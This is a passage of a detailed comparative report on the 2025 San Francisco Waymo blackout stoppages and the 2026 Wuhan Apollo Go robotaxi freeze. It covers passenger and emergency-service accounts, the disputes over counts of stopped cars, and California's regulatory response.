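The same stop can be very dangerous for the driver behind. A car travelling at 80 km/h covers about 33 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time and needs roughly another 41 metres to stop under firm braking. A driver who first sees the robotaxi from 50 metres away, when the van in front swerves around it, will hit it or have to swerve too. TechNode reported several rear-end collisions in Wuhan. The danger lasts as long as the car is stopped, and some cars were stopped for a long time.

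It also grows with the number of stopped cars, as the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr argued, according to the South Korean newspaper 전자신문 (2026). A second stopped car on the same stretch can block the lane drivers were using to get round the first and delay the crew coming to remove both.

Whether Apollo Go's cars had to stop in their lanes depends on the cause. Stopping there is justifiable if a car has lost its sensors, but a car that has lost only its connection can still detect its surroundings and steer. Zhu said that the affected cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. If he is right that communications failed, the stoppage involved both a lost connection and a design that let cars with working sensors stop in moving traffic. The design failure seems more serious, because an operator can make lost connections rarer but cannot prevent all of them.

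To pull over without a connection, a car needs a map stored on board that shows hard shoulders, lay-bys and exits. It must determine its position without corrections sent over the mobile network, for example by matching what its sensors detect to the map. It then has to find gaps in the traffic and cross one lane at a time, which may be slow on a busy ring road. On an elevated expressway without a shoulder, it may have to keep going to the next exit. At 40 km/h, reaching an exit two kilometres ahead takes three minutes, so the software must let the car drive that long without remote help.

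That involves some risk, and a company might reasonably prefer its cars to stop sooner. But it is technically possible, since Waymo says its cars can already do it. China's draft national standard would also require cars to handle a lost connection using their onboard systems, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026). The car in Lu's case evidently had somewhere to go, since it eventually went there.

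### How the cause differed from San Francisco's

Several articles on Wuhan attributed both stoppages to the same mechanism. Cheng wrote that the San Francisco power cut had triggered a built-in "minimum risk condition" that required Waymo's cars to stop in place, and EVMagz gave a similar account. These accounts do not match Waymo's, which described a backlog of confirmation requests. The comparison therefore lends little support to the idea that Wuhan's cars were following a normal safety procedure.

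| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Outside trigger | Power cut that darkened traffic signals | None known |
| What the cars lacked | Timely answers from remote staff | Unknown; possibly contact with the backend |
| Connection to the operator | Apparently working for most cars | Unknown; working for some SOS calls |
| Source of the explanation | The company, in a public filing | Police, in a preliminary notice |

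In San Francisco, the cars suddenly needed more help than Waymo's staff could give. In Wuhan, if Zhu is right, the cars needed no more help than usual until they lost contact with the service that provided it. In that case, Waymo's repairs would have done little for Apollo Go. Letting cars cross dark traffic signals without asking does not help a car that has lost contact with its backend, and neither does hiring more people to answer requests that never arrive. eWeek's *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan* recommended failover systems, which switch to spare equipment when the main equipment breaks. These would help with a failed server or link, but would not have shortened Waymo's queue of requests.

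In both cities, many cars appear to have depended on one shared service. Waymo's cars depended on a pool of remote staff, and Apollo Go's probably depended on a connection or a set of servers. This dependence becomes more dangerous as a fleet grows. A larger fleet sends more requests to remote staff in a blackout, so a backlog becomes more likely unless staffing or software keeps pace. A failed connection or server can also stop more cars in a larger fleet, even if such failures become no more frequent.

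## Testimony from passengers and emergency services

When the cars stopped, the passengers inside and the emergency crews stuck behind them tried to phone the operators, and many waited a long time for an answer. The one San Francisco passenger who described his ride in detail walked home after a few minutes. Some passengers in Wuhan sat in stopped cars amid fast-moving traffic for well over an hour. San Francisco's emergency services documented a delayed ambulance and obstructions at two fires, but Wuhan's have published nothing comparable.

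### A short walk home in San Francisco

*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) includes an account from Michele Riva, a 30-year-old AI engineer who was going home in a Waymo on the evening of the blackout. He said the car kept moving through quieter streets, even with people crossing in front of it. A minute from his destination, it stopped without warning at a very busy junction where the traffic lights were out. Riva waited a couple of minutes, spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support, then walked the last couple of blocks.

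Riva thought the crowd of pedestrians had confused the car. The car may instead have been waiting for remote assistance, and he could not have told the difference from his seat. He said "it's better safe than sorry" and tried to book another Waymo the next day.

Riva's experience does not quite match the procedure Waymo described to the CPUC. The company said its support staff contact riders when a car's software detects an interrupted trip, but Riva called them himself and couldn't get through. Waymo also said that it tells riders in a stopped car to stay seated with their belts on, but that they may leave if they judge it best.

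The CPUC's judge asked whether the stopped cars had passengers and, if so, how they got out safely. Waymo described its general practice but gave no number. Riva's account therefore cannot show what was typical. A passenger using a wheelchair or carrying a sleeping child might have found the same two blocks much harder.

### Stranded on Wuhan's expressways

Several of the Wuhan cars stopped on ring roads, which Courthouse News' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes as elevated roads without traffic lights, built for fast traffic. Getting out of a car there is much more dangerous than at a city junction. In the roughly three seconds a person needs to walk across one lane, a car at 80 km/h covers about 65 metres, while a car at 30 km/h covers about 25. The faster car also hits with about seven times the energy. A passenger who reaches the edge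 of an elevated road may also find a barrier and a drop instead of a pavement.

Lu Guanggu's car stopped on the Third Ring Road, and a journey that normally takes about 20 minutes took nearly two hours, he told Wang of Jiemian News. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* has a fuller account from a man surnamed Lu, almost certainly the same person. Large trucks were speeding past on both sides. He filmed the car's emergency calls being cut off repeatedly. An agent on a separate customer hotline promised to send a specialist, but nobody had come after nearly an hour, so he called the police. Traffic officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m. and escorted him off the elevated road.

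The two versions differ on how the rescue began. Lu told Jiemian News that the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, whereas City News Service attributes the rescue to his call to the police. Both could be true if the SOS line failed at first and worked later. If the driver at the scene moved the car by hand, its steering and motor were working, which helps narrow down the cause of the failure. The car's departure doesn't show that Baidu could have restarted it remotely.

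A woman surnamed Zhou told City News Service that she had boarded a robotaxi at about 8:30 p.m. The car kept warning her of a problem and advising her not to open the door, and after more than ten minutes it stopped on an elevated road. She tried the emergency contact in the car and customer service in the app for a long time before anyone answered. The agent promised to send a specialist, but none had come an hour and a half later. Passing traffic police got her out.

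A 26-year-old livestreamer who gave his name only as Luka told Bloomberg that his car stopped on an expressway about 15 minutes into his trip. *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, Insurance Journal's republication of the story, reports that he made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes before reaching customer service, which told him to stay in the car. After an hour in the car, he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive it somewhere he could get out safely.

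The passenger whom Red Star News interviewed had a much easier time. FintecDaily reported that the agent who answered the SOS call offered a refund and suggested that the passenger get out. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away, much as Riva had.

The passengers' rough estimates also suggest that some cars stopped several minutes before police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. Zhou's estimates put her stop at about 8:40 to 8:50. Lu said at about 10:40 that he had been stuck for nearly two hours, which suggests a similar time.

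### Conflicting advice and uneven compensation

Passengers received conflicting instructions. The screen in the Red Star passenger's car displayed an instruction to stay inside with the seat belt fastened, but the agent then suggested leaving. Luka's agent told him to stay. The agents may have been adapting their advice to the location, since staying in the car is sensible on an expressway but leaving is sensible on an ordinary street. On an expressway, a belted passenger is better protected than a pedestrian but is still at risk from any driver who notices the robotaxi too late. The advice to stay depends on help arriving soon, which did not happen for Lu, Zhou and Luka.

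Some of the agents may have known very little. One told City News Service that they were unaware of a widespread malfunction and could look into a case only with a vehicle number.

Compensation varied too. Apollo Go offered Lu the ride free, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers (about $6 in total). He told Jiemian News that this did not make up for the lost time or the distress. The Red Star passenger was offered a refund, while Zhou said she had paid the full fare and that customer service had not mentioned compensation. These accounts date from the first days, and Apollo Go may have settled later complaints more consistently.

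### Whether the doors were locked

The better evidence suggests that passengers could get out of the stopped cars. A traffic officer said in the video cited by Reuters that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. Lu said the same of his own car, and the Red Star passenger used the door without trouble. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), however, reported that the failure left some passengers locked inside for up to 90 minutes and that some people "simply couldn't open the car doors".

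The claim that passengers were locked in probably came from a loose use of "trapped". Chinese reports used 被困, which can mean trapped or stranded. Phoenix's technology desk wrote that passengers were 被困 on main roads, which doesn't imply that the doors were locked. Zhou's account could also have encouraged the idea, since her car told her not to open the door and she waited about an hour and a half. One of the hundred cars could have had a faulty door, but it is very unlikely that passengers were generally locked in.

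However, a working door was little use to a passenger stopped in the middle lane of a ring road. The police statement that passengers got out safely is compatible with Lu's two-hour wait, because it doesn't mention how long people waited.

### Collisions without reported injuries

Videos showed some cars being hit from behind, according to Wang of Jiemian News, and TechNode reported multiple rear-end collisions. The Morning's *Mass robotaxi malfunction halts traffic in Chinese city* (2026) more cautiously describes one video that appears to show a collision on a highway. eWeek mentions reports of minor collisions. None gives the number of collisions, and some may be describing the same clip.

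It is also unclear whether drivers ran into stopped robotaxis or into other cars that had braked to avoid them. A count of damaged robotaxis could easily miss the second kind of crash.

Police wrote that nobody was hurt, and none of these reports contradicts them. Low-speed collisions often cause no injury, but neck pain after a rear-end collision sometimes appears only the next day, and the police issued their notice within hours. The notice is good evidence that nobody was seriously injured, but weaker evidence that nobody was injured at all. Given the speeds on those roads, the outcome seems partly due to luck.

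### An ambulance and two fires in San Francisco

The blackout would have strained San Francisco's emergency services even without robotaxis. The city's 911 centre took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the fire department received 801 calls for service in 24 hours, up from its usual 507. Firefighters had to free people from lifts and check alarms set off by the power cut. SFMTA, which reported these figures on behalf of the city's emergency agencies, said the large majority of the 911 calls did not involve driverless cars.

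Fire department dispatch records identify three incidents in which a Waymo got in the way. At the burning substation that caused the blackout, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for the units arriving behind them. The other two incidents overlapped, shortly before Waymo suspended its service:

| Time (p.m.) | Ambulance bound for Natoma and 7th streets | Fire near Grant Avenue |
|---|---|---|
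| 5:14 | Sent out, then stopped on the way by a disabled Waymo | |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline to have the car moved | |
| 5:32 | | Crews sent out; city asks driverless car companies to avoid the area |
| 5:36 | | First crew arrives |
| 5:37 | | City repeats its request to avoid the area |
| 5:43 | | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo fully blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 | | A dispatcher is still on hold |
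| 5:55 | Staff call again to ask when a Waymo crew will come | |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA did not say what was wrong with the patient or whether the delay did any harm. Some of the delay may have come from ordinary congestion, since the agency acknowledged that the effects of the power cut and the stranded cars are hard to separate.

The first crew reached the Grant Avenue fire in four minutes, so the Waymo delayed only the reinforcements. That is less serious than delaying the first crew, though a growing fire can badly need a second engine. This was probably the blocked fire engine that prompted Mayor Daniel Lurie to text Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m., because the time fits and dispatchers were then on hold about that street.

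Three incidents are about 0.4% of 801 calls, though the city's records are incomplete. SFMTA also recorded seven cases in which Waymos blocked transit vehicles, one for 41 minutes.

To clear a stopped robotaxi, firefighters may first walk up to it and try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they try to speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. The company can then try to move the car remotely or release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. This is manageable when someone at the company answers at once, but on 20 December getting an answer often took much longer.

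### The hearing of 2 March 2026

City supervisors questioned Waymo and the emergency agencies at a committee hearing on 2 March. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, said dispatchers had made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call had lasted 53 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* and other news reports say the caller was on hold for all 53 minutes, while SFMTA had written in an earlier filing that it was "most of that time".

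The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, an average of about five minutes each. Without the longest, which lasted 53 minutes, the average falls to under three and a half. Even three minutes is a long time for a dispatcher with other emergencies waiting. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the wait with a state rule, not yet in force, that calls for an answer within 30 seconds.

Waymo's representatives said the surge in requests from the cars had also slowed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA. This is plausible because Waymo counts the team that deals with the police among its 70 remote assistance staff on duty. An event that strands the cars can therefore also make it harder to report them.

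But the blackout does not fully explain the hotline's failure. SFMTA wrote that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers called the hotline five times over 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and that Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text. Those calls averaged more than seven minutes, longer than on the night of the blackout. Waymo therefore had six months' warning that the hotline could fail.

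Waymo apologised at the hearing. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said that the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps" and called its delay in contacting the city unacceptable, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The apology focused more on communication than on the decision to keep carrying passengers.

Carroll objected to emergency crews becoming "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied on them too much. Wang reported for KGO-TV that Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, gave the supervisors an example. A Waymo had entered an area the city had asked companies to avoid and was encroaching on a fire scene, so a firefighter left other work to deal with it. The fire and emergency departments wanted their avoid-the-area notices fed directly into Waymo's software. KQED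 reported that Cooper would not commit to that.

Michael Magee, who handles Waymo's government relations in California, had opened by saying that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. If that is right, the benefit is large and could well outweigh the harm from one evening of stoppages. However, crash statistics do not include a patient who waits 40 extra minutes for an ambulance, so the figure does not address Carroll's complaint. The problem can also occur without a blackout. The day before the hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

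### Waymo's two cars and the city's four incidents

In January, the CPUC's judge asked Waymo how the stoppages affected police, firefighters and other first responders. Waymo replied that it could not speculate about their experience but knew of two cars that first responders had disengaged and moved by hand. It did not mention the ambulance, the fires or the calls to its hotline.

Two weeks later SFMTA reported at least four incidents in which first responders had relocated stopped driverless cars. The accounts may differ partly because SFMTA and Waymo define moving a car differently. A firefighter who gets a car to move with hand signals might record having relocated it, while Waymo would not count that as moving it by hand. The city's figure also covers driverless cars in general, so it could include another company's car.

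More importantly, a count of cars moved by hand is a poor answer to a question about emergency response. An ambulance can wait behind a Waymo for 40 minutes without any first responder moving the car, and Waymo's total would not include that delay. The company was right that it could not know everything crews had experienced, but it could have reported how many calls its hotline received and how long callers waited.

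The city has its own interests, since it has wanted more influence over robotaxis for years, and SFMTA used the same filing to ask for stricter emergency planning rules. But the city gave times and places that Waymo could check against its logs. Waymo's representatives did not dispute the main incidents at the hearing, and declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### How far the accounts can be generalised

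Passengers who had a bad ride have more reason to talk about it than those whose ride went mostly well. Bloomberg found Luka because he had posted videos, and as a livestreamer he was more likely than most passengers to do so. A passenger whose Waymo crossed six junctions with dark traffic lights and arrived ten minutes late probably didn't describe the ride publicly.

The Wuhan interviews may also come from fewer people than they seem to. Several outlets quoted a man stuck on an expressway for nearly two hours, but some gave a full name, some gave part of one and some gave none. Phoenix's technology desk described a man whose SOS calls were cut off and who rang customer service more than 20 times, an account that closely resembles Lu's. Reports that "some passengers" waited nearly two hours could be based on the accounts of one or two people.

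The testimony may also omit some of the worst experiences. The patient waiting for the delayed ambulance in San Francisco has given no public account, and a driver in a minor collision in Wuhan may have dealt only with an insurer.

### The gap in Wuhan's evidence

Police and rescue teams in Wuhan got passengers out car by car, TechNode reported, and had evacuated everyone by the early hours of 1 April. The city's transport authority said calls to the traffic police line had surged from 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, according to eWeek, citing the South China Morning Post. The authority did not give the number of calls.

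Wuhan has no known equivalent of San Francisco's dispatch records. No ambulance service, fire brigade or hospital in the city has published an account of delays that evening, and no official has testified in public about how quickly Baidu answered the police. The stoppage may still have delayed emergency crews. Cars stopped on elevated expressways, where vehicles behind them cannot easily turn off, could hold up an ambulance at least as badly as a car stopped on a San Francisco street.

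Passengers' accounts suggest that Wuhan's police, like San Francisco's firefighters, did work the operator should have been ready to do. San Francisco's crews were mostly trying to get cars out of the way, but Wuhan's officers also had to rescue passengers. Wuhan's emergency dispatchers presumably log when ambulances leave and arrive. Comparing that evening's times with those from an ordinary Tuesday evening would give a first indication of whether the stopped cars delayed ambulances.

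## Counts of stopped cars and which incident was larger

The best-known figures do not show which incident was larger, because San Francisco's 1,593 is a number of stops and Wuhan's "at least 100" is a number of cars. More cars may have stopped in San Francisco, although Wuhan has a reputation as the larger failure. Passengers waited longer in Wuhan, and the service there stayed shut for far longer.

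### San Francisco's 1,593 stops

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars entered the area without power between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages there, or about 1.9 per car. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest a person retrieved it.

Waymo has not said how many different cars stopped. Even if all 829 did, 764 of the stops were by cars that had already stopped. If only 400 did, each stopped about four times on average.

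Several accounts report the number of stops as a number of cars. SFCTA wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", and Local News Matters wrote that the blackout made over 1,500 of them inoperable. That is nearly twice the number of cars in the affected area, since a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the outage zone. It also exceeds Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet, which *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) put at 800 to 1,000. "Inoperable" is also wrong, because nearly all the stops ended with the car driving away.

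Wang of KGO-TV correctly reported "nearly 1,600 vehicle stoppages", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for nearly 1,600 vehicles.

### What the stoppage measure counts and misses

The CPUC (2024) introduced stoppage events as a reporting category for cases in which driverless cars "get stuck during operations", and hoped the data would help the public understand the effects on safety. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* changed how much detail companies must report about each stop.

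The definition covers only stops of two minutes or more in which the car needs outside help. Waymo said that some of the 1,593 stops may have come from congestion, a crowded merge or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, which seem not to fit that definition. The company explained that it can't always tell whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. For example, a car might wait three minutes behind a delivery van, as a human taxi driver would, and receive a suggested path from a remote worker just before the van drives off. The stop could count even if the car would have moved at the same moment without the suggestion.

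Waymo's point about ordinary traffic is reasonable, though the company has an interest in making the total look less serious. Outsiders cannot correct for ordinary stoppages because Waymo has not published how many occur on a normal Saturday. If the usual number is 200, the blackout probably caused most of the 1,593, but if it is 1,000, the blackout may have caused fewer than half. Waymo reports stoppage data to the CPUC every quarter but still claims those reports are confidential.

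One obstruction can also produce many events. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, sent the CPUC a photograph taken that day of at least ten Waymo cars lined up at a junction in North Beach. If the first car was waiting for an answer and the others were stuck behind it, each could have logged a stop.

The measure does not capture all the disruption. The alliance objected that stops much shorter than two minutes can cause long queues, especially when traffic lights are out and drivers are unsure whose turn it is. A car that hesitates for 110 seconds at each of five junctions adds nothing to the total, although it holds up traffic for more than nine minutes, and a car that blocks a street for 50 minutes adds only one. The total also excludes stops after 11 p.m. and stops outside the affected area, whose boundaries Waymo did not give. SFMTA noted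 that stoppages continued on later days.

About a quarter of the city's 42 reported incidents involved more than one driverless car, and a fifth mentioned emergency services. Even with several cars in some incidents, the reports cover only a small part of the 1,593 stops, which gives some support to Waymo's view that many stops were minor. But most people who drive around a stationary car don't phone the city about it, and SFMTA excluded complaints that gave no specific location.

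Dividing the stops by Waymo's 7,000 crossings of dark signals would not give a failure rate. Some of the stops happened elsewhere, and a car that waited three minutes at a dark signal and then crossed it may be counted in both figures.

### Whether people retrieved 62, 63 or 64 cars

Waymo reported the percentage of stops that ended with the car driving on, but not the number of retrievals. The retrieval counts in circulation differ because that percentage was rounded in different ways.

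If "over 96%" of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, at most 63 stops required retrieval, which puts the share that drove on at 96.05%. SFMTA wrote that "as many as 64" might have required retrieval because it rounded up 63.7, which is 4% of 1,593. But with 64 retrievals, the share would be only 95.98%. SFCTA wrote "at least 63", although 63 is the maximum.

A count of 62 would also fit, giving a share of 96.1%. So would any lower count down to 48, assuming Waymo would have written "over 97%" if the share had exceeded 97%. The city officials' figure of "more than 60", which Wang reported, and the alliance's "some 60 or so" are therefore plausible but not certain. None of these figures is an independent count.

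If each retrieval involved a different car, the maximum of 63 retrievals is 7.6% of the 829 cars. That assumption is probably close to the truth because Waymo was bringing cars in after it suspended the service.

Some of the 63 cars may not have been blocking traffic, since Waymo's figure includes cars that had parked out of the way and were later collected. Still, tow truck operators told Axios that they had towed Waymo cars for hours before the service reopened.

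### Where Wuhan's numbers come from

AP attributed its count of "more than 100" cars to the police statement, while Reuters attributed "at least 100" to a traffic officer. AP's attribution is probably a mistake, because the police statement quoted by FintecDaily mentions several cars but gives no total. The Verge's *Baidu apollo robotaxi freeze china* (2026) was more careful, calling the number unclear before giving the estimate.

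The officer's estimate changed as other outlets repeated it. Internet Info Agency (2026) wrote "up to 100", turning the officer's minimum into a maximum, while Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* gave "hundreds". In July, Phoenix gave about 80 to 100 without naming a source. TechNode reported that witnesses and passengers spoke of dozens, but a person stuck on one ring road could not see the cars stopped on another.

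The highest specific figure is 200, but the evidence for it is weak. Carscoops (2026) reported "around 200" about a month after the stoppage, but had written "dozens" in the previous paragraph. It also cited an unnamed source who said Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. That source might have known how many cars were involved, but Carscoops did not attribute the 200 to them. *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis* (McDee, 2026) attributed "as many as 200" only to "some reports". The officer set no upper limit, so 200 is possible, but 100 is the better working figure.

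Estimates of the Wuhan fleet's size vary by a factor of two. The lower figure, more than 500 cars, is old. The OECD's *Fatal braking failure sparks safety concerns for China’s Wuhan robotaxi fleet*, an AI-generated summary, gave it in August 2024, and The Verge was still using it after the stoppage. The higher figure, more than 1,000, is more recent and probably more accurate. Briefly's *Over 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan in mass fleet failure* also gives it.

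A hundred cars would be 20% of a fleet of 500 or 10% of a fleet of 1,000. Those percentages would double if 200 cars stopped, and 100 cars would be less than 10% if the fleet had grown well beyond 1,000 by March 2026. The stopped cars would be a larger share of the cars working that evening, since some of the fleet was presumably charging or parked, but Baidu has not published that figure.

### Why a retrieved car differs from a halted car

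The figures of 63 cars in San Francisco and 100 in Wuhan seem to count different things, so they don't show that Wuhan's incident was about 60% larger. The San Francisco figure leaves out a Waymo that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away, whereas the Wuhan figure would probably include such a car, because the officer was describing cars affected by the failure, however they eventually got moving. Some of the 63 may also have been parked harmlessly at the kerb.

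Waymo has not published the closest equivalent to Wuhan's figure, which would be the number of different Waymo cars that stood in traffic for a long time. That number would reach 100 if about one in eight of the 829 cars had a long stop, which is quite possible on an evening with 1,593 stops.

Another way to compare the incidents is by total stopped time. Each of Waymo's stops lasted at least two minutes, so they totaled at least 53 hours. If Wuhan's 100 cars stood still for an average of an hour each, their total was 100 hours. Waymo's stops would have matched that if they averaged about 3.8 minutes. If half of them were ordinary traffic stops and are excluded, the other half would have needed to average 7.5 minutes. Those averages are not implausible, so San Francisco could have had more stopped time than Wuhan even though its individual stops were mostly shorter.

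Wuhan probably had more cars stopped at the same time, since many of its cars stayed where they stopped. If half of Waymo's 1,593 stops began between 5 and 8 p.m., about 4.4 began each minute. For 100 cars to be stopped at once, the average stop would have had to last about 23 minutes, which seems long given that nearly all of the cars drove on by themselves. If those stops all began within one hour, though, an average of 7.5 minutes would be enough.

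San Francisco's disruption was more concentrated geographically. The blackout covered about a third of a city of roughly 120 square kilometres, whereas Apollo Go's zone in Wuhan covered 3,000 square kilometres. But a car stopped in the fast lane of an elevated ring road can hold up far more traffic than one on a side street, so the number of stopped cars per square kilometre is a poor measure of the disruption to traffic.

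### Which incident was larger

| Measure | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Total stops | 1,593 of two minutes or more | Not published |
| Cars immobilised | At most 63 retrieved; number halted not published | At least 100 halted; other reports give 80 to 200 |
| Share of fleet | Under 8% of cars in the area retrieved | About 10% to 20% halted |
| Longest reported wait | 41 minutes, for a transit vehicle behind a Waymo | Nearly two hours, for a passenger in a stopped car |
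| Length of suspension | About 22 hours | About four months, then a partial return |

Nobody has published a total number of stops for Wuhan comparable to San Francisco's. If each affected car in Wuhan stopped once and stayed where it was, the total would be about 100, far fewer than in San Francisco, though many of the San Francisco stops were brief or routine.

The rows for immobilised cars and fleet share compare cars retrieved in San Francisco with cars that halted in Wuhan, which could make Wuhan's stoppage seem larger even if it wasn't. The percentages also use different denominators. Waymo's is the number of cars that operated in the affected area that day, while Wuhan's is an estimate of the whole city fleet. If 200 of Waymo's cars had long stops, its share would be 24%, higher than most estimates for Wuhan.

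Reported waiting times suggest the Wuhan incident was larger, since no published account from San Francisco describes anyone sitting in a stopped Waymo for nearly two hours. The 41-minute figure is the delay to a transit vehicle, so it is not directly comparable. San Francisco may also have had longer waits that nobody reported.

The two incidents differ most clearly in how long service was suspended. According to Briefly's *Waymo resumes service in S.F. after cars stalled during blackout*, Waymo announced its return at 3:51 p.m. on the Sunday. That was about 22 hours after it had suspended the service. Nusca reports that the service reopened on Sunday evening, which may reflect New York time (6:51 p.m.). The suspension in Wuhan lasted about four months, according to Phoenix's technology desk. These durations are a good measure of how much service each city lost, but a poor measure of how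 many cars failed on the night, because companies and authorities also decide how long to keep a service closed.

The Wuhan stoppage was therefore probably worse for the passengers caught in it, and it certainly interrupted service for longer. There is no good evidence for the claim that more cars stopped there. The claim could be tested if Waymo published how many different cars stopped and how long each stop lasted.

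## What American authorities did

As far as the public record shows, no authority fined Waymo over the blackout, suspended its permits or added conditions to them. California's two robotaxi regulators asked the company what had happened, but neither appears to have published findings. New state rules on emergencies took effect in July 2026, but their main requirements come from a law that California passed in 2024. The state did bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026, for reasons unrelated to the blackout.

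### Two inquiries without published findings

Nothing suggests that either state agency ordered Waymo's suspension on the Saturday evening or had to approve its return on the Sunday. A CPUC spokesperson said the commission was looking into the specifics but gave no details of the review's scope, Mexico Business News reported. The DMV said it was talking to Waymo and other companies about emergency response and working on regulations, according to Insurance Journal.

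There is little public record of the DMV's inquiry. It is unclear whether the agency examined Waymo's logs or considered whether the company had breached its permit. It may have treated the blackout only as another case to consider while finishing regulations it had already drafted.

The CPUC's inquiry is easier to follow because it took place within a public proceeding, which the commission had opened on 28 August 2025 to write rules for driverless passenger services. On 6 January 2026 it sent the companies involved a list of questions, first about the blackout and then about matters such as airports and children travelling alone. Axios reported that at the conference three days later, Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, kept the number of stopped cars confidential but conceded that they had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

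Stoddard's claim of trade secrecy would be stronger for ordinary days than for one evening when a third of the city had no power. When Waymo released its stoppage total on 30 January, it said in a footnote that it still claimed confidentiality for other stoppage data. Because Waymo volunteered the total, the commission did not need to decide whether it was a trade secret, and the same dispute could arise after the next mass stoppage.

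The written answers were also incomplete. The commission had asked how long the stoppages went on before Waymo acted, and whether other companies' cars had stopped too. Waymo gave no durations for individual stops and did not address other companies. It described a team of incident managers on duty around the clock, with more than 100 specialists available to support them, but did not say what those people had done on the afternoon of 20 December.

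The California Gig Workers Union, which speaks for ride-hailing drivers, wanted the commission to go further. It asked for clear standards on emergency response and for the state to suspend a company's permits after dangerous encounters. Cindy Reyes, a union staff member, said regulators should publish their investigations. The union's members compete with Waymo for passengers, and one driver told Axios that self-driving cars should make up no more than 5% of the state's ride-hailing fleet. The request for published findings is still reasonable, because the public so far has only Waymo's account of its logs.

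The CPUC proceeding appears to have produced no rule or finding about the blackout by early December 2026. The proceeding is a rulemaking, which sets future requirements for every company and is poorly suited to deciding whether one company broke existing ones. The lack of a penalty therefore does not mean that the commission cleared Waymo.

On 14 August 2026, eight months after the blackout, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. Their letter also addressed Waymo's request to use a new vehicle, the Ojai (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026).

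### AB 1777 and the DMV's rules

Assembly Bill 1777 became law in September 2024, nearly 15 months before the blackout. Its emergency requirements took effect on 1 July 2026. The California DMV proposed changes to its own regulations in April 2025, in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026.

The rules arrived four months after the blackout, but their two best-known limits, 30 seconds to answer a call and two minutes to redirect a fleet, were already in the 2024 law. The blackout may have influenced details that the DMV settled later, though California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the rules, does not mention the blackout.

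| What a robotaxi company must do | Time limit | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Answer emergency officials on a dedicated phone line | 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Answer an official who uses the car's voice link | 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area | Two minutes | 1 July 2026 |
| Pass a police notice of noncompliance to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority | 1 July 2026 |
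| Report immobilised cars to the DMV | Every quarter | First full quarter after the rules took effect |

The law requires the person who answers to know the car's situation and be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If a car has an override that lets someone at the scene move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the override and train them to use it.

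An emergency geofencing message is an order to keep cars out of an area. The law lets dispatchers, police officers and other first responders send one by any commonly available means of communication, including a phone call. The message must state the restriction's initial length. In March Waymo had declined to promise the city a direct feed of such notices into its software. Waymo still doesn't need a direct feed if its staff can pass on every message within two minutes.

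These rules would have helped on 20 December, but probably less than one would expect from the numbers. A 30-second answer would have been much better than the dispatcher's 53-minute call. At 5:32 p.m., the city first asked companies to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue. Under the new law, Waymo would have had until 5:34 to instruct its cars to stay away, nine minutes before dispatchers called about a Waymo fully blocking the street.

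However, the two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, and the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A Waymo stuck at a traffic light without power could receive the order and still be unable to leave.

The 30-second limits apply only to calls from people, not to a car's own confirmation requests. They could worsen a backlog of those requests if Waymo moved remote assistance staff from the requests to the phones. Dispatchers would then get quick answers, but more cars would stand still. A company can avoid this by keeping enough staff in reserve for both, or by reducing the number of requests, as Waymo says it has done.

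Other parts of the regulations are more relevant to the failure that experts suspect in Wuhan. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company applying to run driverless cars to monitor them through a redundant communications network, and to explain what the cars will do if the connection fails or weakens. The company must also describe how a car with a failed driving system will come to a controlled stop, which includes moving out of active traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". That phrase gives companies considerable discretion, though a company would find it hard to defend stopping in a traffic lane if the car could have pulled into an empty lay-by beside it.

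#### Notices, reports and restrictions

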